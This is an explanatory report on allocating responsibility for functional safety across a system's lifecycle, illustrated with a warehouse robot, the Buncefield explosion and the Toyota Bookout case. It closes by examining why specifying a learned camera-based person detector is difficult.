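A proof test looks for dangerous failures that the equipment's own diagnostics can't detect. It matters most for functions that rarely act. If a part fails at a random moment between two tests, it will on average have been broken for half the interval when the next test finds it. The probability that the part is out of action when needed is therefore about:

failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

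Suppose the electronic shutdown on the pressurised tank has 2 × 10⁻⁶ undetected dangerous failures per hour. If the operator tests it every year, the probability that it fails when needed is 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.009, which meets the limit of 1 in 100. If the operator saves money by testing the same equipment every three years, the probability rises to 0.026. This is only SIL 1, which is less protection than the designers promised, and the tank will over-pressurise about once in 380 years instead of less than once in 1,000.

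The calculation assumes that the test finds every hidden fault. A test that sends an electronic signal without moving the valve will not find a stuck valve, however often the staff repeat it.

The robot's daily check with a 70 mm rod catches faults that appeared overnight and limits how long the robot can go on missing stops that nobody reports. But at fifty encounters a day, a fault that appears during a shift will probably endanger somebody before the next check.

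### Recording demands and failures

A demand is an occasion when the safety function has to act. *The IEC61508 Operators' hymn sheet* (2017), a short guide from the 61508 Association for the staff who run equipment, tells them to record every demand, whether or not the function worked, and every equipment failure. Designers can only estimate in advance how often demands and failures will occur, and the records show whether those estimates were right.

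Schneider Electric's *IEC 61511 best practice compliance* describes a process heater with a safety function that shut it down when its fuel gas pressure fell too low. After budget cuts, the plant cleaned the gas filter once a year instead of every three months. The filter clogged more often, and the heater tripped five times in five years. The filter wasn't part of the safety system, so regular proof tests would not have revealed the problem. An auditor found it by asking about the trips and repeating the safety calculation with the new demand rate. If the designers had expected one trip in ten years, for example, the risk would have been ten times what they calculated.

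A robot makes about fifty safety stops a day, so its controller has to log them automatically. But the controller can't log a person the scanner never detected, so the warehouse company has to learn about those cases from its workers. A worker who expects to get in trouble for standing in the wrong place may not report a near miss.

Two credible reports of missed stops in the first year are enough to make the claimed failure rate very doubtful. The parties allowed one missed stop per 1,000 robot-years, or about one every 20 years for a fleet of fifty robots. If the robots met that target, the chance of any missed stop in the first year would be only about 5%, and the chance of two or more would be about 1 in 800.

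IEC's draft includes a model for using these records. The operator compares actual rates of failures and demands with the figures in the risk analysis. If a rate is too high, someone revises the analysis and may request a modification. A systematic failure leads directly to a modification request. The comparison can require three firms to cooperate, because the operator has the reports, the integrator has the risk analysis and the developer can look for a fault in the scanner. A purchase contract should therefore specify who receives the reports and how quickly they must respond.

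Older sites often don't make this comparison. SLR Consulting's *Functional Safety Assessment Stage 4* reports that sites with older systems generally lack performance monitoring, checks on the original design and overall safety management. SLR recommends that such sites review all lifecycle stages. It has a commercial interest in this recommendation because it advises on these reviews, but a site with no performance records has few other ways to assess its system.

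### Bypasses, alarms and competence

A bypass temporarily disables a safety function, for instance so that a technician can free a robot that has stopped against a pallet. The 61508 Association says staff must not run equipment with a safety function bypassed or known to be faulty unless the firm has specified other measures and put them in place. For the robot, the firm might limit its speed to walking pace, require a hand-held switch that stops it when released, and keep everyone else out of the aisle.

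If the technician forgets to end the bypass, the robot could miss fifty stops the next day, as many as the parties had allowed in 50,000 years. The operator should decide who can authorise a bypass, record when it starts and make it end automatically if possible.

Safety-critical alarms and faults need a written response and enough time to carry it out. For example, an instruction to clean the window of a robot's scanner when the warning light comes on is incomplete if the scanner can lose sensitivity within an hour and the cleaner comes only at midnight. The operator has to assign the task to someone on every shift, or have the robot stop if the window isn't cleaned in time.

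The duty of competence extends to everyone who affects the safety function, including the people who clean the scanner, so employing one certified expert does not meet it. The 61508 Association's *The IEC61508 Senior Manager's hymn sheet* (2017) says that people are the part of a safety system most likely to fail and that buyers hardly ever ask about them. The association gives no data for this ranking, but its criticism is fair when a buyer collects component certificates and never asks who will do the daily check.

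### How to make a change

A modification starts with an authorised request. Under IEC's draft, the work then goes as follows:

1. The request describes the change, the reasons for it and the hazards it might affect.
2. An impact analysis works out how the change could affect safety, both during the work and afterwards. It also considers any other changes under way at the same time.
3. Somebody with authority decides whether to go ahead, based on that analysis.
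4. If the change affects functional safety, the engineers return to the earliest lifecycle phase it affects and carry out all the later phases again.
5. They record the request, the analysis, the new test results and every document they had to update.

The 61508 Association adds that the people who work with the safety function should hear about the change and receive new training. The engineers can't assume the original tests are still suitable, because a test designed for an empty building may be dangerous or impractical in a working warehouse.

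Suppose the warehouse company wants to raise the robots' top speed from 1.5 to 2 metres per second. The impact analysis should find at least these effects:

| Effect of the higher speed | Work to repeat |
|---|---|
| The zone has to grow from about 1.5 m to 2.5 m. | Set and test the new zone, and check that the aisles have room for it. |
| The robot has 78% more energy, because energy rises with the square of speed. | Estimate again how often a missed stop would kill, and recalculate the failure target. |
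| The brakes absorb 78% more energy in a stop from full speed. | Check the brakes' wear, failure rate and inspection interval. |
| Workers who step out from behind a rack have less time to react. | Study the rack ends again and consider a local speed limit. |

If the technician changes only the speed, a robot that detects somebody at the edge of the old zone will still be moving at about 1.3 metres per second when it reaches them. Enlarging the zone fixes that problem, but the higher speed could also make a missed stop more deadly. If a missed stop killed 1 time in 50 instead of 1 in 100, the target would tighten to SIL 3, and the robot's present parts would no longer meet it. The integrator might then need a different scanner, better brakes and an assessor from an independent department. Even a quick change to the settings can therefore require the integrator to return to the hazard and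 risk analysis.

The company could avoid much of this work by allowing the higher speed only in aisles closed to people. It would then need a reliable way to keep people out and to slow the robots before they leave.

Changes to the building can affect safety even when the robot stays the same. A3's description of R15.08 Part 3 includes managing change in the current operating environment as well as in the robot application. Moving the racks can create a blind corner, and polishing the floor can lengthen the robot's stopping distance. The operator controls the building and may be the only party that knows about such changes, so it has to compare the current building with the environment the manufacturer specified.

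### Who answers for a change

IEC assigns duties by phase, so a firm that makes a change is responsible for redoing the work it affects. If the warehouse company pays the integrator to raise the speed, the integrator must analyze the impact, reset the zone and repeat the tests. The operator must still supply accurate information about loads, floors and staffing, and make sure somebody assesses the change properly.

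If the warehouse company's own technician raises the speed, the company becomes the integrator for that change, even if it does not realise this. The original integrator's evidence covers only 1.5 metres per second, so the company needs its own evidence for the higher speed and somebody competent to produce it. The original integrator may still share responsibility if its manual gave the wrong stopping distance, or if it let anyone change safety settings without a password. However, if the manual permits 2 metres per second and the robot enlarges its zone automatically, the technician has used the robot as designed, and the original integrator is responsible for whether the zone is right.

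A third party can cause the same problem without changing the safety software. Suppose another firm supplies the route-planning program, and an update makes the robots drive faster. That firm may never have considered its program safety-related. The integrator can prevent this problem by having the safety controller enforce a speed limit that the planner can't change. Without that limit, the stopping function depends on the planner's speed commands, and the operator should not install the update until somebody has analysed its effect on the zone.

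When the scanner's developer issues new software, it has to analyse the change, test it and update the safety manual. The integrator then has to check that the new version still suits the robot. Even a bug fix could add 20 milliseconds to the response time, and a retrained camera detector could change in ways that are harder to find. The operator should install the new version only after the integrator approves it. If the integrator has gone out of business, the operator has to either keep the old version or hire someone else to do the check.

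Under the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, a firm that substantially modifies a machine, including by digital means, takes on the manufacturer's legal obligations for it. For example, whether a speed increase is substantial depends partly on whether it raises the risk enough to require new protective measures and whether the original manufacturer planned for it.

All of this depends on knowing which software and settings each robot has. The 61508 Association expects developers to keep master copies of released software and its documents for as long as the software is in use, and to record who approved each change and why. The operator needs similar records of its own settings. If a robot hits someone and the only record of its speed limit is the value now in its memory, investigators may not be able to tell whether the integrator set that value or someone changed it later.

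## Tracing a failure back to the party that owed the missing work

After an accident, investigators can learn more by starting from the safety function that failed and working back through the lifecycle than by starting with the person nearest the accident. That person usually gets attention first, but is often only the last of several people who could have prevented it.

### A procedure for tracing

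1. Save the evidence before anyone resets the equipment. This includes software versions, settings, logs and the positions of switches.
2. Name the safety function that should have prevented the harm and state what it should have done. If no such function existed, the gap lies in the hazard analysis or the specification.
3. Establish how the function failed. A worn part raises questions about inspection and replacement, while a systematic failure means that somebody made or missed a mistake.
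4. Go back through the lifecycle one phase at a time. At each phase, ask who owed what work, whether they did it, and whether the result reached the people who needed it.
5. Carry on after finding the first gap, because there may be others.
6. For each gap, ask whether the missing work would have prevented or reduced the harm, and whether the organisation had the information, skills and time to do it.

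For the warehouse robot, an investigator would look for these records:

| Phase, latest first | Work to look for | Who normally owed it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Impact analysis and repeated tests | Whoever made the change |
| Operation | Daily rod tests, near-miss reports, record of bypasses | Operator |
| Integration | Zone calculation and measured stopping distance | Integrator |
| Handover | Response time for each setting, and the assumptions of use | Developer to integrator, then integrator to operator |
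| Scanner development | Tests that trace back to the 80-millisecond requirement | Developer |
| Specification | Which people and postures the robot must detect | Integrator or its consultant |
| Hazard and risk analysis | Hazards considered and dismissed, staffing figures | Integrator, with the operator's information |

Suppose a robot hits a picker, and its log shows that the scanner took 240 milliseconds to respond instead of 80. The commissioning notes show that the integrator's technician raised the scanner's setting from two sweeps to six because of dust, without enlarging the zone. If the safety manual gave the response time for six sweeps, the integrator failed to use it. If the manual gave only the 80-millisecond figure, the developer also failed to provide information the integrator needed. The warehouse company may also have missed a chance to prevent the collision, if its staff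 reported near misses and nobody acted on them. An investigator who stopped at the log would have written "incorrect setting" and perhaps blamed the technician.

To find out who owed the missing work, the investigator should read the contract first. The 61508 Association advises firms to write the division of roles into the contract or specification. ABB's *Functional safety handbook* quotes an IEC clause that requires any organisation with overall responsibility for a phase to specify all the management and technical activities needed for functional safety in that phase. If the contract omits a task, that organisation should have noticed that the task had no owner.

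Specialists disagree about whether tracing a failure should end in a single cause. In *Investigating accidents and incidents*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, defines a root cause as the failing that leads to all the others, and says it usually lies in management, planning or organisation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that accidents arise from a combination of factors and may have no single root cause.

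The robot example supports Kroll and colleagues. The incomplete manual didn't cause the warehouse company to ignore near misses, so a list of gaps is more accurate than one root cause. Their argument also implies that going back phase by phase can miss some causes, since a shortage of staff or pressure to deliver can damage the work in every phase without appearing as a missing task in any of them. If several gaps turn up in one firm, the investigator should ask what its managers rewarded and what they refused to pay for.

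### The phases where control systems go wrong

*Out of control* (2003), by the regulator HSE, analysed 34 incidents involving control systems and assigned each a primary cause. It described 12 in detail and summarised the other 22, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004). The incidents included fatal crushing, amputations, gas releases and a drilling rig that tilted.

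| Phase of the primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 21% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Nearly two-thirds of the incidents came from specifications or later changes, so better programming alone would have prevented few of them. Investigators therefore have good reason to read the specification even when they have found a broken part.

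The percentages are much less reliable. Even if the 34 incidents had been a random sample, the true share for specification could be anywhere from about 30% to 60%, and HSE used incidents it knew about rather than a random sample. HSE also kept the analysis unchanged from the first edition in 1995, so all the incidents happened before IEC published IEC 61508, though HSE maintained in 2003 that the lessons still applied.

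Giving each incident one primary cause also hides the other causes. An HSE inspector who reviewed about 100 later incidents found more than one cause in every case, according to the Society of Operations Engineers. An investigator can describe almost any accident as something the specification should have covered, which may inflate the number of incidents blamed on specification. Knowing the phase where an error arose doesn't identify the firm responsible, because a bad specification might come from an operator that gave the wrong information or from a consultant who never asked for it.

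### Buncefield

In December 2005, petrol overflowed from Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot in England and exploded. A switch in the tank's roof should have prevented this by sounding an alarm and closing the valves on the incoming pipelines when the petrol rose too high.

The official account is the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, which HSE and the Environment Agency published in 2011 after the criminal cases ended. The tank's ordinary level gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m., so its three alarms could not sound. Petrol began to overflow at 5:37. By the time the vapour exploded, just after 6:00, more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire lasted five days. Nobody died, but the industrial estate next door was nearly empty early that Sunday.

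The switch had a test lever. Raising the lever imitated a full tank, and the horizontal position was for normal use. The maker also sold the switch for detecting low levels, and staff tested that version by lowering the lever. Lowering the lever on a high-level switch disabled it. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but Tank 912's switch had none, so the lever could drop after a test. Testing more often would not have fixed this systematic failure, because each test gave staff another chance to leave the switch disabled.

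The first gaps, working back from that night, were the operator's. The site's staff tested the switch without knowing that it needed a padlock. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle. They did not always log the fault, so the operations manager didn't know how unreliable the gauge was. The supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes for 84 hours in a week. The site's safety report required a formal review before anyone replaced critical equipment. Nobody did one when the site replaced the switch in 2004, although the new switch needed a different test procedure.

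Motherwell Control Systems installed the switch and maintained the gauge. Its staff thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. They had not obtained the necessary information from the maker, so they could not pass it on to the site. They also never worked out why the site kept calling them about the gauge.

TAV Engineering designed and made the switch. It knew that its customers used such switches at high-hazard sites, but it did not tell them that the padlock was critical or ask what this switch was for. The lever's lower position served no purpose on a high-level switch, and a rigorous design review could have led TAV to remove it. After the explosion, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from dropping.

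The investigators did not let one firm's failure excuse another's. They accepted that Motherwell ought to have been able to rely on TAV, but thought Motherwell's experienced staff should have known better. They expected the operator to understand its own safety equipment, especially since it could draw on the expertise of large oil companies. Independent auditors had also missed the problem, because they checked that procedures existed but not whether anyone followed them.

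The site's legal operator was Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd (HOSL), a joint venture between Total and Chevron that had a board but no employees. Total's staff ran the site. HOSL's board met twice a year and never scrutinised the safety report, which a contractor had written. The investigators concluded that HOSL could choose how to carry out its legal function but "could not delegate its obligations as operator".

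Five companies were sentenced in July 2010, with these fines:

| Company | Role | Plea or verdict | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total UK | Ran the site | Pleaded guilty | £3.6 million |
| HOSL | Legal operator | Found guilty of failing to prevent a major accident; admitted pollution | £1.45 million |
| British Pipeline Agency | Ran the neighbouring site, which also leaked | Pleaded guilty | £300,000 |
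| Motherwell | Installer and maintenance contractor | Found guilty | £1,000 |
| TAV | Switch maker | Found guilty | £1,000 |

The figures for the fines come from The Independent's *Buncefield blast companies sentenced to pay £9m*. The official account gives only £2.6 million for Total, but the newspaper's figure fits better with the almost £10 million in fines and costs that HSE's *Buncefield response* reports.

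The fines don't show how the blame was shared. The Independent reported that Motherwell had gone into liquidation, so a large fine would have achieved little. The two convictions, with fines of £1,000 each, still matter because the prosecutors used a law that protects people who don't work for the firm. The switch maker owed a duty to people near the depot even though it had no staff there.

### Toyota and the Bookout verdict

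Investigators could see how the switch at Buncefield had failed, but in the best-known American case about car software, the two sides disagreed about whether the software had failed.

In September 2007, Jean Bookout's 2005 Toyota Camry sped down a highway exit in Oklahoma and hit an embankment. The crash seriously injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The Camry's software controlled the throttle, which lets air into the engine and so sets its power. Schwarz's family and Bookout argued that the software had held the throttle open.

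Their case relied on two software experts. Michael Barr examined Toyota's source code for more than 20 months in a guarded room, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), which campaigns for functional-safety rules for cars. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University examined the design and engineering process. He did not see the source code, according to his later slides, *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (Koopman, 2014).

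Koopman mainly criticized the car's architecture. It had two signals for the position of the accelerator pedal and two chips to process them, but both signals passed through one shared converter. The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013) records his explanation of a safer design, in which each computer has its own input and the two compare results. They keep running if their readings are close, such as 15 and 16 degrees, and shut down if the readings are far apart, such as 16 and 30. With a shared converter, both computers can receive the same wrong number, and comparing results won't reveal the error. Koopman testified that this arrangement went against every safety standard he had ever seen.

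Barr focused on a part of the program the court called Task X, which set the throttle and also ran many of the safety checks. If a corrupted bit of memory stopped Task X, the throttle could stay open while the checks that should have closed it stopped working too. A watchdog program was supposed to detect when a task stopped, but Barr testified that it could not do so for a major task. He concluded that Task X stopping had more likely than not caused the crash.

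The same procedure traces these criticisms to several pieces of work that Toyota owed. As developer of the engine control system, Toyota had to remove single points of failure and review its code, but the experts found no proper code review. One function that calculated the throttle angle was 1,300 lines long, and there was no plan for testing it on its own. As integrator, Toyota had to check the parts it bought, but it had not checked the source code on the second chip, which its supplier Denso provided.

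#### Coding rules as evidence

No American law required Toyota to follow a software safety standard, and ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars, did not appear until 2011. The plaintiffs therefore compared Toyota's work with voluntary guidelines that the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA) had published in the 1990s, and with MISRA C, its rules for writing safer code in the C language. Toyota's own coding rules included only 11 of MISRA's, and its programmers sometimes broke those.

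Barr counted 81,514 violations of MISRA C. Such a number is weak evidence about a particular crash, though it impresses a jury. NASA had earlier checked parts of the code against 35 of the rules and found 7,134 violations, most of which concerned shorthand definitions called macros. Koopman cited Toyota data on entertainment software that suggested one major bug for every 30 violations. At that rate, Barr's count would imply about 2,700 major bugs in the engine software, but this estimate is too crude to take literally. The violations support the claim that Toyota's process was careless, but they don't show which error opened Bookout's throttle.

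#### What NASA had and had not shown

Toyota could cite a NASA study for support. In 2010 the American road safety regulator asked NASA to look for an electronic cause of unintended acceleration, and NASA's engineers did not find one. Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, then announced that there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas".

He went further than the evidence allowed. NASA's engineers had little time and did not analyse the software on the second chip. They also believed that the car's memory could detect and correct flipped bits. Barr testified that Toyota had told NASA this in an email, and that the 2005 Camry had no such protection. NASA's study is some evidence in Toyota's favour, because a capable team looked for a fault and found none. But the study could not rule out a rare fault.

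#### The dispute over the cause

Toyota's lawyers argued that Bookout had pressed the accelerator by mistake and reached the brake too late. Toyota's software expert testified that no realistic fault explained the crash and that the car's safety checks would have caught any realistic failure. The plaintiffs pointed to the skid marks, one of them 150 feet long, which suggested that she had been braking for some time.

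Under one of those safety checks, the second chip should have detected a mismatch and closed the throttle if the driver pressed or released the brake after Task X died. Barr's explanation therefore works best if Bookout was already braking when the task died and never fully lifted her foot. A driver leaving a highway might well have been braking, but nobody had a recording of what her foot did.

Koopman also estimated how often hardware faults would occur, assuming 0.2 dangerous faults per million hours for each chip. One year's production of about 430,000 Camrys, driven an hour a day, would run for 157 million hours a year and have about 31 such faults. That many faults is a strong argument that Toyota needed a design that could survive them. For a single car, however, the same rate is one fault in five million hours of driving. The jury had to weigh that small chance against the chance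 that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal, and then consider the skid marks.

In October 2013, the jury found for the plaintiffs, awarded $3 million in compensation, and concluded that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" for others, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case* (2013). Toyota settled before the jury could add punitive damages and continued to deny that its software was defective. Engineers also kept arguing about the case. David Cummings published a critique of it and Koopman published a rebuttal, according to Chapman's post to a mailing list of safety engineers, *Koopman replies to concerns over Toyota UA case* (2017).

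The evidence that Toyota's engineering fell short of accepted practice was much stronger than the evidence that these shortcomings caused the crash. The jury's verdict does not settle whether they did, because a civil jury needs only to find a cause more likely than not. The $1.2 billion that Toyota paid in 2014 to resolve a criminal investigation does not settle it either, because that investigation concerned only floor mats and sticking pedals.

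### How the law uses standards

In a negligence case, the injured person generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. A standard mainly helps the court decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, because it describes what careful firms do and was written before the accident by people with no stake in the case. Toyota's critics could use MISRA's guidelines in this way even though Toyota had never promised to follow them.

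ABB, which builds industrial control systems, says that regulators and lawyers who suspect negligence use IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 to judge whether a firm followed good practice. ABB has an interest in saying this because it sells compliant systems, but the claim is plausible, since courts have few other detailed descriptions of good practice.

British workplace law requires employers to protect their workers and other people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and a defendant in a criminal case has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A firm that ignored a recognised standard will find that hard, unless it can show that it did something at least as good. Prosecutors don't have to show that the breach injured anyone, because exposing people to the risk is the offence.

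### Whether compliance should be a defence

A firm that did follow the standard will want to use that as a defence, and it has a fair argument. Engineers need to know before an accident how much work is enough, and a jury that has seen the injury may think the danger was more obvious than it was. A standards committee usually knows more about the technology than a court does. If following the standard gave no legal protection, some firms would have less reason to pay for compliance.

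The UK Supreme Court gave this argument considerable weight in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* in 2011. Workers in knitting factories had lost some of their hearing at noise levels below the 90-decibel limit in an official code. The court decided by three votes to two that an average employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s. Employers who knew more than most about the risk could be liable earlier. HSE similarly tells firms in its guidance *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* that following it will "normally" be enough to comply with the law.

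In the classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeal court still held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. The same objection applies to safety standards, because industry experts write most of them and the standards can take years to catch up with new technology.

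Claims of compliance may also be wrong. HOSL's safety report said the site complied with industry codes, but the joints in the walls around its tanks were neither leakproof nor fire-resistant, as the codes required. If the report had protected HOSL from liability, the people harmed by the explosion would have borne the losses from the company's failure to check.

The US federal vehicle safety act explicitly preserves a manufacturer's ordinary civil liability even if it has met a federal safety standard. Some states give manufacturers more protection. Texas, for example, presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met a mandatory federal standard for the risk in question, but an injured person can rebut this by showing that the standard was inadequate. Meeting a voluntary standard such as IEC 61508 would not create this presumption.

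The best rule seems to be to treat compliance as strong evidence that the other side can rebut. The weight of that evidence should depend on whether the standard dealt with the hazard that caused the harm. If a relay fails in the scanner, the developer's compliant hardware analysis is a good defense. If the robot hits a kneeling picker whom nobody considered, the same analysis is almost irrelevant. A firm that knows of a danger the standards committee missed should still have to address it.

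### What contracts can move

Firms often use contracts to decide who will pay. In an indemnity, one firm promises to cover another's losses. The robot's integrator might agree to indemnify the warehouse company for any injury caused by a badly set zone. If the warehouse company pays £200,000 to a picker injured this way, it can recover the money from the integrator.

The picker never signed that contract, and it does not limit her claim. Firms can use a contract to divide losses between them almost however they like, but British law prevents a business from excluding its liability for death or injury that its negligence causes. A contract also cannot transfer the duties that Parliament set in workplace safety law. The warehouse company can hire someone to inspect the robots, as HOSL relied on Total to run its depot, and still face prosecution if nobody inspects them.

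Contracts are more useful before an accident, when they can make sure somebody does the work. The Buncefield investigators criticised the "casual relationship" between the site and Motherwell. They wanted a formal contract that stated what safety-critical work involved, set out an agreed way to report faults, and included up-to-date equipment specifications. Such a contract might have led somebody to ask about the padlock.

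Total wanted the joint venture to bear liability for the negligence of the supervisor on duty that night, which would have passed part of the cost to Chevron. In 2009, the High Court in London held Total liable instead. Process Engineering's *Buncefield trial ends with modest fines for safety and pollution offences* put Total's estimated liability for damages at up to £750 million, about 200 times its fine. An indemnity can also fail to shift the cost if the firm that gave it cannot pay. If the robot's integrator goes into liquidation, as Motherwell did, the warehouse company may have to pay the picker's whole claim itself.

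## Writing a specification for a learned component

Investigators trace a failure by comparing what each firm did with what it should have done, much of which is usually set out in a specification. This comparison is harder when a safety function depends on a learned component, which is software that gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from rules a programmer wrote.

Suppose the integrator replaces the robot's laser scanner with a camera and a detector that reports whether a person is in the way. The scanner sweeps low, so it misses a worker leaning down from the rack above, and the robot stops for a loose strip of plastic wrap just as it does for a leg. A camera can show the worker's whole body, and a detector that recognises people could ignore the plastic.

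To make the detector, the developer collects pictures of warehouses, and people label everyone in them. A training program then adjusts millions of numbers inside a neural network until the network's outputs mostly match the labels. Nobody chooses those numbers individually or can read a rule for recognising people from them.

### What the specification can state

Much of the detector's specification can look like the scanner's. It might include these requirements:

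| Subject | Example requirement |
|---|---|
| Operating domain | Indoor aisles with at least 100 lux of light, wet or dry floors, speeds up to 1.5 m/s, and adults who stand, walk, kneel or reach |
| Response time | Switch off the output within 200 milliseconds of a person entering the zone |
| Miss rate | Miss no more than 1 in 18 million encounters with people |
| Behaviour when unsure | Stop if the picture is dark, blurred or blocked, or if the detector cannot rule out a person |

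The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the detector has to work. If a power cut reduces the light to 5 lux, below the level the domain covers, and a robot hits a picker, the developer has met the specification, and the investigator should ask why the robot was still moving.

The response time goes into the same calculation as before. A detector that takes 200 milliseconds instead of the scanner's 80 lets the robot travel another 18 cm before it brakes, so the zone has to grow from about 1.5 to 1.7 metres.

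The miss rate comes from the risk target. The parties allowed one missed stop in 1,000 robot-years, and a robot that meets people fifty times a day has about 18 million encounters in that time. A real specification would have to be stricter, because this figure leaves no allowance for failures of the brakes or the controller.

The specification also has to define an encounter, because the miss rate per picture is a poor guide to the miss rate per encounter. The detector might examine 30 pictures a second, and a picker whose grey coat blends into a grey floor in one picture will probably blend into it in the next. If the detector missed a person in 1 picture out of 100, it would therefore probably miss three in a row more often than once in a million, which would be the rate if the misses were independent.

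An average miss rate can also hide a much higher rate for the people most at risk. Suppose 1 encounter in 10,000 involves a kneeling person, and the detector misses half of those people and nobody else. It succeeds in 99.995% of encounters, yet the robot misses a stop about every 400 days, some 900 times as often as the parties agreed. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI in functional safety, warns that metrics can obscure safety problems in this way. The specification should therefore set a maximum miss rate for every posture and group of people that the hazard analysis identified.

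A specification can only partly define how a detector should behave when its output is uncertain. Ordinary software can check whether a picture is too dark, but the detector's confidence score comes from training and may be very low for a person unlike anyone in the training pictures. A requirement to stop at any score above 5% does not protect a person the detector scores at 1%.

### What it cannot state

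The scanner's specification refers to something at least 70 mm wide, and a test rod can stand in for a leg, so its developer never had to define a person. The camera detector's developer does, and each attempt leaves somebody out. "An upright shape with a head above shoulders" excludes a kneeling picker. Adding kneeling still excludes an arm reaching out from behind a rack. It also excludes a person in a wheelchair, which is the example TR 5469 gives of the difficulty.

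The phrase "any visible part of any human body" would include them all, but it describes the world, and the detector receives only numbers. A one-megapixel colour picture consists of three million numbers, and nobody can write down which arrangements of them show a person. Engineers can tell whether someone is in a picture, but they can't state the rule they use.

*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes this problem using a framework developed by the software researchers Zave and Jackson. The requirement (R) is what people want to be true in the world, the specification (S) is what the machine must do, and the domain assumptions (D) are facts about the surroundings that hold whatever the machine does. The design is sound if D and S together guarantee R.

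| | Laser scanner | Camera detector |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The robot stops for a person in its path | The same |
| Domain assumption | Legs are at least 70 mm wide and reflect the laser | Pictures in service resemble the training pictures |
| Specification | Switch off within 80 ms when something 70 mm wide enters the zone | A rule for which pictures show a person, which nobody can write |

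Some of the domain assumptions are also easier to check than others. An engineer can measure legs, but it is much harder to tell whether new pictures resemble the old ones closely enough, and that assumption may stop being true when the warehouse company buys new uniforms.

Researchers who try to prove mathematically that a neural network behaves correctly face the same gap. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), realistic inputs usually have no precise definition, so most specifications cover a small region around each training example. For the robot, such a specification might require that the network still detect a kneeling picker whenever the brightness changes slightly. This requirement is useful, but it does not cover a picker who kneels at a different angle.

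### How training data becomes part of the specification

Under TR 5469, the choice of training data and the loss function together replace a formal specification of behaviour. The loss function is the formula used in training to measure how bad each error is. If only 1 training picture in 100 contains a person and all errors count equally, a detector that never reports a person is right 99% of the time.

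The weights in that formula are safety decisions. Suppose a miss counts *k* times as much as a false stop, and the detector thinks there is a probability *p* that a person is present. Stopping is the better choice when:

- *p* × *k* > (1 − *p*) × 1;
- so *p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *k*).

If missing a person and stopping unnecessarily count equally, the robot should stop only when a person is more likely than not to be present. If a miss counts 1,000 times as much, the robot should stop when that probability reaches about 0.1%. An engineer who chooses this ratio, *k*, to reduce annoying stops changes the stopping function, just as one who shortens the scanner's zone does.

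The data determine the rest. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes training data as in effect an encoding of the requirements, and names four properties that the data need. For the warehouse, they would mean roughly this:

- complete: the pictures cover the whole operating domain, including the night shift and the lowest racks;
- relevant: they leave out conditions the robot will never meet, such as snow;
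- accurate: collecting and processing the pictures has not distorted them;
- balanced: there are enough kneeling people for the detector to learn from, even though kneeling is rare.

AMLAS, a method for building safety arguments about learned components, derives data requirements from the safety requirements, as *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) explains.

Several people may write this part of the specification without thinking of it as one:

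| Decision | Who might make it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which sites and shifts to photograph | Developer, depending on which operators let it in | No pictures of people in dim light |
| Who counts as a person | Author of the labelling instructions | "Label people who are at least half visible" teaches the detector to ignore an arm |
| How to label a doubtful picture | Labeller working for a contractor | A crouching figure becomes "background" |
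| How much worse a miss is than a false stop | Engineer who runs the training | The detector waits until it is nearly certain |
| What a ready-made network learned earlier | The network's supplier | Nobody at the developer knows |

The labelling instructions deserve more attention than they get. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) argues that general data requirements, such as the size and balance of a data set, often overlook the labels' properties. TR 5469 gives an example policy in which two people label each image and a third labels a random 10%. This would catch carelessness but not a bad instruction, because all three people would follow it and leave out the arm.

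Data also lack the traceability that developers of conventional software rely on. An engineer can trace the scanner's 80-millisecond requirement to particular code and tests. But if the developer adds 5,000 pictures of kneeling pickers to address a hazard, engineers have no matching part of the network to inspect, and the pictures may make the detector worse at recognising people who carry boxes.

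Even excellent training data only partly specify what a learned component should do. Two networks can match every label in the training set and still give different answers for a new picture, and the data do not determine which answer is right. Engineers also lack a mature method for specifying the data. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) cites recent surveys that found this to be an open problem.

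### The argument that the old allocation fails

Some people conclude that standards such as IEC 61508 cannot divide responsibility for a learned component at all. The argument runs:

1. Whether a firm has met a duty depends on comparing its work with a specification.
2. A learned component has no complete specification.
3. So nobody can show that any firm has met or missed its duty.

Suppose the camera robot hits a picker kneeling behind a half-open carton and breaks the picker's leg. Each firm has a defence. The developer can point out that no requirement mentioned cartons, the integrator installed the camera as the manual instructed, and the operator kept the lights on and the lens clean.

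The concern arose early in the car industry. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) observed that the car standard relied on engineers to specify a component's behaviour and then verify it, and asked what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. A training set takes the place of a specification, but it is necessarily incomplete. They also found that many of the standard's software techniques suited ordinary program code but not neural networks, and they recommended changes to it.

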